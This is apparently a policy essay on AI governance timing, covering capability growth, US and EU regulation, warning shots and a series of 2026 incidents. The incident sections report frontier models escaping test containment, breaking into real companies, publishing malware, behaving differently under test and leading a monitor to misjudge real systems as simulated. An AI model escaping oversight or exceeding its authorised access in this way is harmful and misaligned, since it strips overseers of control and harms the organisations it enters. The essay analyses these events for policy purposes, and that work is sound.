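If *p* is one in 100,000, the chance is about 10% with 10,000 users, 63% with 100,000 and over 99.99% with a million. A million people is less than a thousandth of the weekly users OpenAI reports. The value of *p* is invented, and good safeguards would lower it, but at any similar value the risk nears its maximum long before national adoption figures move much.

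One skilled group can use a new model for cyberattacks the week it gets access, but defence depends on thousands of hospitals and utilities finding and fixing their own weaknesses. The risk therefore grows if such organisations adopt AI slowly. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, partly addresses this by directing the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI-enabled defensive tools.

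Biological misuse is further complicated because nobody can recall a tool once its developer has published it. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those, or about 14% of all the highest-performing tools, are fully open source. Only 3% of the 375 biological tools surveyed had any safeguards.

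### Models used only inside companies

A model that a company uses only for its own work can still be dangerous. It might damage the company's systems or help build a successor faster than anyone can check it. Companies already use models heavily in their own work. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026), an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, describes frontier models as writing their own internal code. Zhou reported that by August, agents inside Anthropic were working six times as many hours as its employees.

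Companies also have new models before anyone else does, so even a public that fully understood the released models would be behind. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as they have recently, a company whose internal models are six months ahead of its public releases has models with time horizons 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, times as long as those its customers can use.

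The public has little evidence about how capable unreleased models are or what companies use them for. METR's heavily redacted October assessment of Anthropic is one of the few outside checks.

Many rules do little about this because they take effect when a company releases a model. Under the June order, developers may give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. A developer can ask for an assessment of a model still under development, but the 30-day period never starts if the developer doesn't plan to share the model. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, goes further by requiring large developers to summarize for the state how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

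### Why policy comes early, late or in bursts

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and people depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. If this applies to AI, early rules will often target the wrong problems, and late ones will meet resistance from those who have built on the technology. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse.

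In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained why governments act by describing three largely independent streams: problems that get attention, proposals that specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as a new government. When the three come together, a policy window opens, and it may close within months. If Kingdon is right, AI rules will come in bursts, after elections or alarming events, and will mostly consist of proposals already drafted.

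The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly (extract reproduced by barnoldlaw, 2026). According to *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026), governments that act too early may entrench weak or badly aimed measures, while those that wait for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Because evidence emerges slowly, studies of harm will tend to describe older systems than the ones officials have to regulate. If a study takes a year to appear, the time horizon of the best models will have grown about tenfold by then at the recent pace.

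### US policy since ChatGPT

US policymakers became much more active on AI after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports that the number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 bills in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, and enacted 14 of them. In October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which required developers to tell the government about the largest models they were training.

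US policymakers then retreated from regulating AI. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. PRIA's *U.S. Ditches AI Rules to Stay Ahead in Tech Race* (2025) summarises another order from that month, which began removing other rules that the administration thought would slow innovation. In July, the White House published a plan for winning what it called the "AI race", according to Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

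The June 2026 order partly reversed this. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* attributes the change to new frontier models.

Neither capability nor public concern explains these reversals by itself:

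| Date | US federal policy | Longest METR time horizon | Adults more concerned than excited (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's order on AI safety | About 3.5 minutes | 52% |
| July 2025 | Plan to win the "AI race" | About 2 hours | 50% |
| June 2026 | Trump's order on testing frontier models | At least 16 hours | 52% |

Policy would have become stricter throughout if it simply followed capability after a delay, and would have barely changed if it followed public concern. Kingdon's account fits events better, because a change of government came before the retreat of 2025. The June order is harder to explain by effects people had felt, since officials seem to have reacted to what new models could do, without a rise in general public concern. Three dates can't establish a theory, but they cast doubt on the idea that governments act only after most people have noticed a change.

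Congress has moved more slowly. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In September Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill. It would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan,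 2026).

Congress had passed neither proposal by the November elections, which opened another policy window. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That question combines concern about AI with local opposition to construction, so the answers don't clearly show what voters want Congress to do about frontier models. Trump will still be president and could veto a bill.

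### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, began to apply in August 2025. That is a little over 51 months. At METR's long-run doubling time of seven months,

51.4 / 7 ≈ 7.3 doublings, and 2^7.3 ≈ 160

So the time horizon of the best models grew roughly 160-fold between the proposal and the duties. The same calculation works for other stages:

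| Stage | Date | Doublings since the proposal | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political agreement on the text | December 2023 | 4.5 | 23 times |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 5.6 | 49 times |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 7.3 | 160 times |
| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 9.1 | 530 times |

These figures are probably too low for the later years. METR measured a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, which implies about seven doublings between January 2023 and August 2025 alone.

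The factor of 160 overstates how out of date the Act was when the duties began. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations, largely after ChatGPT's release had made the need clear. The duties began 20 months after the political agreement of December 2023, a delay of just under three doublings. Many of the duties, such as keeping technical documentation, also don't depend on how long a task the model can finish.

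The history supports both sides of the argument about timing. If the EU had legislated as fast as it could in 2021, its law would have barely covered the models people now worry about most. But because a bill was already moving through the institutions when ChatGPT appeared, legislators could add rules for these models to it. The US had no comparable bill, and its main response was an executive order that lasted less than 15 months.

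The EU has since postponed other parts of the Act, including its rules for "high-risk" systems, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before the duties began, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

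The shorter postponement is 16 months. During that delay, time horizons would grow about fivefold if they doubled every seven months, and 22-fold at the recent pace. The delay still matters less than a similar delay to rules on cyberattacks would, because harm from automated hiring depends largely on how many employers use it. But people whom these systems already treat unfairly will go longer without protection.

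The Omnibus loosened the Act, but it also banned some additional uses of AI and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The new bans took effect on December 2, 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

### What officials know and expect

Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 local elected officials in the US in spring 2022 and another 504 in spring 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, a change far too large to be due to chance. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%. The share of officials expecting AI to have a negative overall effect by 2100 also rose, from 35% to 55%.

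They did not feel ready to act on these views. Of those surveyed, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, compared with 30% who felt adequately informed, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. Most expected AI to increase surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%), and about half expected it to reduce jobs in their community.

Hatz and colleagues suggest that support for regulation is likely to jump again as AI advances. The evidence since then is mixed. General public concern has hardly changed, and federal policy reversed for over a year while the models improved. The survey is also more than three years old, and the county and town officials surveyed don't regulate frontier models. It had no question about what AI could do at the time, so it can't show whether officials' perceptions lagged behind AI's capabilities.

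Some national politicians now describe the problem much as researchers do. In a November letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Senator Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote that the Senate "is acting too slowly" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He wanted a select committee on AI, independent testing of models, and consideration of a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human control. One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, citing recent cyber disruptions (Giella, 2026).

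Senators like these need votes more than information, so Lovely's argument doesn't apply well to them. But Hickenlooper and Van Hollen chose to speak up on AI and may be unusually well informed. A survey that asked all members of Congress to estimate the results of specific tests, then compared their estimates with the actual results, would be much better evidence.

A better-informed public might not help much either, at least through official consultations. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines three government requests for comments on AI. Australia received 510 comments, the US 326 and Colombia 73, and the governments showed little sign of responding to them. Aaronson and Moreno add that officials tend to rely on experts who have developed AI or invested in it. These experts are likely to know what the newest models can do, but many also have a financial interest in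 the rules.

### Acting early or waiting

A simple calculation helps to show where the disagreement lies. Let *q* be the chance that a proposed rule addresses a real problem in a useful way. Let *B* be the harm it would prevent, if so, between now and the date when governments would otherwise act. Let *C* be the cost of a mistaken rule until somebody repeals it. Acting now is better if *qB* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*, which rearranges to

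*q* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If the potential benefit is nine times the potential cost, a 10% chance of being right is enough. If the cost is four times the benefit, the chance has to be over 80%.

People who want to wait usually think that *q* is low or *C* is high, and both concerns are reasonable. The EU's missing standards show that a legislature can set duties before anybody knows how to comply with them. A mistaken rule can also entrench the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and audits that a start-up can't. But *C* depends heavily on the form of the rule. An American president can revoke an executive order in a day, as Trump did, while the EU took most of a year just to change the Act's dates. Adding an expiry date or a compulsory review would apply Collingridge's advice and lower *C*.

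People who want to act early think that *B* is large, and they are probably right about risks that can cause harm before AI is widely adopted. A government can still help most of the affected workers if it acts once job losses start, but it can't prevent a biological attack that has already happened. Waiting also doesn't produce evidence unless somebody collects it, so after a year of delay without any duty to disclose or report, officials may know little more than before.

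Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's large effects to take decades, prefer a policy of resilience. They think governments should strengthen defences such as computer security and biosecurity, and gather better evidence, rather than restrict who can have powerful models. They worry that such restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies and create single points of failure. An advantage of resilience is that stronger defences are useful whether AI improves quickly or slowly, so in the terms above, *q* is high and *C* is low.

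Defences also take time to spread, which is a weakness of relying on resilience alone. If hospitals adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, they may also be slow to adopt AI-based security, while attackers can start using AI straight away. Better defences elsewhere would also do little to stop a model from sabotaging research inside the company that built it. Governments could both harden hospitals and require companies to disclose internal risks without first deciding whether AI is a normal technology.

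### Rules that don't depend on public perception

Officials can tie a rule to a test result, so that it takes effect when a model passes a threshold, whether or not people have noticed the progress. Xavier recommends "if-then" triggers that would automatically start stricter access controls or independent review. AI companies have already used a version of this approach. BISI reports that in 2025 major developers released models with stronger safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

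A trigger has to go off early enough for the response to work. Suppose a danger begins at capability level *X*, the response takes *T* months to put in place and capability doubles every *D* months. The trigger should then be no higher than

*X* × 2^(−*T*/*D*)

Suppose the danger begins when models can finish 40-hour tasks, and time horizons double every 3.6 months. If a regulator needs six months to respond, it has to start when models can finish tasks of about 13 hours. If the response is a new law that takes 51 months, as the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did, work has to start when models can finish tasks of about eight seconds. No one could have justified an emergency law on the basis of eight-second tasks. A legislature that wants to use capability triggers therefore has to create the powers in advance and leave a regulator to apply them.

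The June order contains a capability trigger. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their ability in cybersecurity. That decision doesn't depend on public opinion or sales, so a perception lag among voters doesn't affect it. But the framework is voluntary, covers only cyber capability and explicitly creates no licensing requirement. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days for government access and that some in the industry wanted 14. At the recent pace, time horizons grow by about 21% in 30 days and 78% in 90, which helps explain why companies cared about the length of the access period.

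Outsiders can't judge how well the framework works. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House met its August 1 deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that it was still unpublished in September. There are good reasons to keep a benchmark of hacking ability secret, but they don't apply to basic facts such as how many models the government has tested and whether any developer has refused.

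Regular audits would give officials information whether or not a model had crossed a threshold, but two a year may not be enough. At the recent pace, time horizons more than triple in six months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so an auditor could miss a whole generation of models. Requiring an extra audit whenever a developer's own tests show a large jump would fix much of this problem.

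Computing power is the easiest trigger to apply, because a company knows how much it is using before a model is finished. Both Biden's order and California's SB 53 set the threshold at 10^26 training operations. But developers keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of performance. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it halved about every eight months. At that rate, performance that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would have taken about 4 × 10^24 three years later, well under the threshold. Xavier points out that many recent gains have come from further training after the main run and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. A fixed compute threshold is useful for deciding which companies to watch, but it is a poor measure of what their models can do.

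Capability tests can also mislead, because models can sometimes tell a test from real use and behave differently, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes. A test can therefore confirm a dangerous ability, but a model that doesn't show the ability may still have it. The developers who added safeguards in 2025 did so because they couldn't rule out the danger, which put the burden of proof in the right place. A legal trigger could do the same by requiring safeguards unless a developer can show that its model lacks the ability, even after testers have tried hard to bring it out.

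Unlike the June order, Van Hollen's plan would require independent evaluation. Whether it would cover models that companies never release depends on how Congress writes the law. Hickenlooper's suggested ban on recursive self-improvement would apply mainly to work inside companies, so inspectors would need access to internal models and research records to detect violations.

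## Recognising a warning shot

Legislators can set a capability trigger long before any model reaches it, but few have done so. Many people expect a frightening incident to prompt action instead. Enough has gone wrong since July 2026 to test Lovely's fear that officials might ignore such an incident.

### What the term means

*What is a "warning shot"?* says the broadest definition covers any AI-caused event that inspires concern, but it prefers to limit the term to dangerous events that raise concern about advanced AI and may lead to strong measures. A much stricter definition would count only events that changed the minds of most people who had dismissed the danger. COVID-19 probably would not meet that definition as a warning about worse pandemics.

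It is more useful to define a warning shot by what it reveals than by whether people react, because a definition that requires a reaction excludes any warning people ignore. How people responded can then be examined separately. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026), a post that favours an immediate halt to frontier development, sets out what a warning shot needs to succeed. The event has to happen early enough to matter, and it has to be striking, sudden and outside what people thought plausible. People also have to blame AI for it and turn against further development, rather than demand more AI for defence, and somebody needs to have a workable policy ready.

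The impression an event makes may have little to do with how serious it is technically. Two cyberattacks illustrate this, though neither involved AI. In 2015, an attack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours and made little lasting impression outside the security field. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in the US did no physical damage, but the operator stopped pumping fuel and drivers started panic buying.

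### The fire-alarm argument

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that no sign would ever be clear enough to make everyone comfortable acting on AI risk. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can match people across the full range of mental work.) He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reacted. When students sat in groups of three, someone reacted in only three of the eight groups, although the expected rate would have been 98% (1 − 0.25³) if each student had acted independently. Only 10% of students reacted when they sat with two actors who feigned indifference.

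In Yudkowsky's explanation, people hide their worry to avoid looking foolish, then take each other's calm as a sign of safety. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving is no longer embarrassing. He expected AGI to be preceded by warning signs, like smoke, but not by a shared signal that would make it acceptable to act on them.

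Yudkowsky argues that people judge how near a technology is by how hard it seems to them, whereas its arrival depends on the few who know most about it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother achieved it two years later. An impressive AI result can also lead people to conclude that the task was easy rather than that AI is strong. Yudkowsky thinks that when the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people mainly learned that chess needed less general intelligence than they had supposed.

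Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, replied that even real fire alarms don't work like this. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing. She thinks societies usually respond to dangers gradually, as evidence builds up and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking first. She accepts that fear of looking scared slows this response, but sees that fear as a bias to correct for rather than total paralysis.

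*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as feats that people once expected to show that AGI was imminent. AI has managed them all without producing agreement that it is, so the evidence so far supports Yudkowsky's view of warning signs. It also supports Grace's view of embarrassment, because worrying about AI is now respectable. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown by September 2026. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast.

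Yudkowsky allowed that alarm might become acceptable near the end, even while experts still disagreed. But shame can't explain why people who openly acknowledge the warning signs don't act on them. Competition between companies and between countries is a more likely reason.

### Surviving a disaster and learning the wrong lesson

*Will there be warning shots?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives another reason for pessimism. It argues that people would not survive a hostile superintelligence, so any AI disaster they do survive will involve a weaker system, and they may draw conclusions only about weaker systems. For instance, after a biological attack planned with AI, companies might say the answer is better AI for pandemic defence.

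The website's main precedent is COVID-19. Scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak, yet by August 2025 most of the world still allowed research that makes viruses more dangerous. The website contrasts this with the 1967 fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood every component, so they could trace the probable cause and redesign the spacecraft. AI developers don't understand their models in that way, and the website predicts that they will use training to reduce bad behaviour without finding out what caused it.

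The argument is strongest for people whose main fear is superintelligence. When a weaker system breaks into companies, that is a direct warning of more break-ins by such systems, and governments could usefully act on that alone.

### Focusing events and the attention cycle

Political scientists have studied for decades when shocks change policy. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, treats "warning shots" as another name for what these researchers call focusing events. Thomas Birkland developed the idea in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, harmful or a sign of greater harm to come, concentrated in one place or group, and known to officials and the public at about the same time. An accident inside an AI company usually fails the last condition,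 because the company learns of it first and gets to write the first account.

The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill met every condition. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil, and television soon showed pictures of dying seabirds. Congress had been arguing over oil-spill liability since the mid-1970s. In August 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which made spillers pay more and phased out single-hulled tankers by 2015. The spill broke a deadlock over existing proposals, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict.

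Even this success took 17 months, which is a long time at the pace AI is improving.

Birkland also found that the response depends on who is ready to use the event. After earthquakes, an organised community of scientists and engineers pressed Congress for measures to reduce future damage. No comparable group did so after hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues similarly that an AI disaster would warn only those who already have some idea of what it would mean.

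Attention then fades. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. Experts worry about a problem that the public ignores, an event causes alarm and enthusiasm for solving it, people realise what a solution would cost, interest declines, and the issue enters a long period of low attention with occasional revivals. Downs thought this happened most with problems that hurt a minority and whose causes benefit many others. AI incidents fit that description well, since intruders got into a handful of firms and over a billion people use the products. He added that agencies and programmes founded during the burst of enthusiasm tend to outlast it. For a lasting response to an AI incident, creating an institution therefore deserves more effort than keeping the story in the news.

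### How a setup error blunts the signal

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an incident should change someone's mind:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the incident if models are dangerous / chance of it if they aren't)

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that current models are dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. Then an incident occurs that is three times as likely if they are dangerous as if they are not. Her odds become 3 to 9, or a 25% chance.

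Her colleague also starts at 10%, but he suspects a setup error that would have led any model to do the same thing. Say that without such an error the incident has a 9% chance if models are dangerous and a 3% chance if they aren't, and that he thinks there is a 50% chance of an error that would cause it regardless. The two chances become

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 54.5% and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 51.5%

The ratio drops from 3 to 1.06, so his belief rises only from 10% to 10.5%. His reasoning is sound, and any error is in the setup.

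A perception lag makes it more tempting to blame an AI incident on human error or a publicity stunt. Someone who still thinks of AI as a chatbot may doubt that a model could break into a company without a person directing it. But if she can't explain the incident away, it should change her view of AI capability more than it changes a specialist's, because she has more to learn.

Low starting beliefs also matter. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which sceptics said that even AI incidents killing 100,000 people or doing over $10 billion in damage would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25%. The small rise reflects their low starting estimate more than stubbornness, since it implies a ratio of about 2.5, close to the first woman's 3. The same ratio would have taken them from 10% to about 22%.

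Anthropic's account of its own incidents changed as this example describes. Its July report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributed them more to operational failure than to model misbehaviour. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. In September, Anthropic withdrew that reading and called the behaviour misaligned. Its researchers had re-run one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through its incident, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the false briefing fully explained the behaviour, the clearer signs should have changed it much more.

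Repeated incidents count as separate evidence only if they are independent. Three independent incidents, each with a ratio of 3, would raise the first woman's estimate from 10% to 75%. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, so they shouldn't count as four independent ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported a case on August 4 that adds more evidence, because a connection left open by mistake can't explain it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

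### The incidents of 2026

| Case | What it showed | Who had the evidence first | When it became public | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Models broke out of a sealed test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 21 | A two-week pause in some training, and new monitoring |
| Anthropic, January onwards | Models attacked real organisations during tests | Anthropic and its testing partner | Three to four months after the earliest of the first three incidents; seven to eight months after a fourth | A halt to cyber tests, a search of past records and an outside investigation |
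| Meta and Google | Other developers' models also entered real companies' systems during tests | The developers | August (Meta) and September (Google) | Both companies confirmed what had happened |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training got past restrictions on internet access | OpenAI | Within a week | A wider pause, until October 1 |
| PHP flaws, October | AI helped researchers find two critical flaws in very widely used software | The researchers and PHP's developers | October 21, though word leaked earlier | Emergency fixes, and limits on access to some websites |
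| UK AI Security Institute, December | Two OpenAI models defeated its hardest simulated network | The institute | December 1 | The institute backed OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the models' cyber abilities |

Anthropic's delay was mostly in noticing the incidents. It began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, found three incidents by the next day and published them within a week. Neither of the two affected organisations it had reached by then had detected anything. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems ran. In another, a model identified its target as real and stopped by itself, although in most re-runs it continued.

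CNN reported the Meta case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and The Indian Express reported the Google case in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. With four developers affected, it is hard to blame the incidents on one company's carelessness. The developers may still share a weakness in how the industry builds its tests.

OpenAI described its first pause in August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had stopped two weeks of training intended to prepare models for release and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. The second pause followed an escape on September 20. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. Kahn's *OpenAI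 pauses training a second time* (2026) reports that security upgrades made after July had proved insufficient, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI also disclosed in late September that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon reports that the agents do not appear to have revealed any non-public information.

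The PHP flaws had the most widely visible effect, but their connection with AI was the easiest to miss. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before they could be fixed. As of October 26, there were no reports of mass exploitation. Readers who couldn't open a page that week saw a website problem, and would have had to read the technical news to learn that AI was involved, in this case by helping defenders find the flaws.

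The UK result harmed nobody and is the clearest evidence of capability in the table. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer one. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded. The models faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra starting access, so sceptics again have an alternative explanation. That explanation is weaker here because the institute says both models also did original security research.

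It isn't clear whether public opinion moved. Pew last measured concern in June, before the first disclosure, and AP-NORC's late-September poll asked a different question. The December result is only days old. A pollster could still gather some evidence by repeating a question from the first half of 2026 word for word and asking people which of these incidents they had heard of.

### Heeded or normalised?

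The incidents had quick effects inside the companies. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic then gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. Disclosure also seems to have become faster, from seven or eight months for Anthropic's January incident to less than a week for OpenAI's September one. Although the companies and failures differ, the faster disclosure suggests that people there still cared about such incidents. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

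The case for normalisation is that frontier development continued. OpenAI paused twice, once for about two weeks and once for less than that. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking precautions but "neither is stopping", and that frontier companies had settled on the milder word "pacing". Both companies had released newer frontier models by November. Condon reports that President Trump agreed with President Xi in September to share information about AI dangers, then told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes".

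Some outsiders barely changed their view. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security firm Sophos, McKerchar had called the OpenAI breach more about containment than about an attacker, and said the lessons of Anthropic's disclosure were the same. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst who joked that Anthropic was boasting of having more break-ins than OpenAI.

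On balance, the companies treated the incidents as serious warnings about containment but only as weak warnings about building more capable models. *If Anyone Builds It* roughly predicted this, though its picture of developers who don't investigate was too harsh, since Anthropic did search its training data for the origin of the faulty reasoning. It found no single root cause, which supports the website's comparison with Apollo 1. In a simulated version of the worst incident, newer models took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. An airline would not accept a 30% repeat rate as a fix, although Anthropic says uncertainty about the simulation makes the figure hard to interpret.

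### The cost of false alarms

The more often an alarm sounds in safe situations, the weaker it is as evidence of danger. Suppose a warning system sounds in 90% of dangerous situations, and someone thinks there is a 10% chance of danger before hearing it. If the system also sounds in 10% of safe situations, the alarm should raise her estimate to 50%. If it sounds in half of them, her estimate should rise only to 17%. Mengesha notes that false positives also create pressure to relax the standards, while false negatives let harm build up unseen.

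Inside a company, false alarms can cause little disruption. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records, a first automated scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents, which involved seven runs, and nothing else as serious. Fewer than one flag in a million pointed to a serious incident, but the scan was still worth doing because nobody had to stop work for each flag. However, automated review is fallible, and one of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated.

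Pausing a training run is more disruptive, so it needs a stricter rule. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive an alert must pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Staff therefore have to justify continuing the run rather than pausing it. If a needless pause loses a day of work and a real escape would set work back 100 days, pausing is worthwhile as long as more than about 1 in 100 unresolved alerts is real.

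Public alarms are the most damaging kind because a government can respond to a real event by acting against the wrong target. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the US invasion of Iraq after the September 11 attacks as proof that a shock can produce a drastic response when officials already want one. The invasion is also a good reason to debate how to respond to a shock before one happens.

### Preparing for the next incident

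Companies and regulators can write down in advance what would change their minds. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive feat that they were confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. Companies and regulators could answer a similar question about danger. A useful criterion might be that a model enters a real system without permission, and does so again after testers have corrected any error in the test setup. The second condition addresses the most common excuse, that the setup error caused the behaviour.

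Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file dated plans stating what they would do in given scenarios. A company might also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. Companies will resist, because a written trigger limits their freedom to decide later. But without a written trigger, they can move the threshold after each incident, and outsiders will find it hard to tell that it has moved.

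A rise in reports of AI incidents can come from more danger per use, more use or more reporting, as Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. The 75 self-driving-car incidents they studied had generated 565 media reports, so counting articles would have overstated the number of incidents more than sevenfold. Incident counts also need to be compared with the amount of use. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision, and it records the miles driven, so researchers can calculate collisions per mile. For other kinds of AI, Abraham and colleagues suggest that expert panels judge which phase a harm has reached, from unobserved through rapid expansion to rare and controlled, as health agencies do when they have incomplete data on an epidemic.

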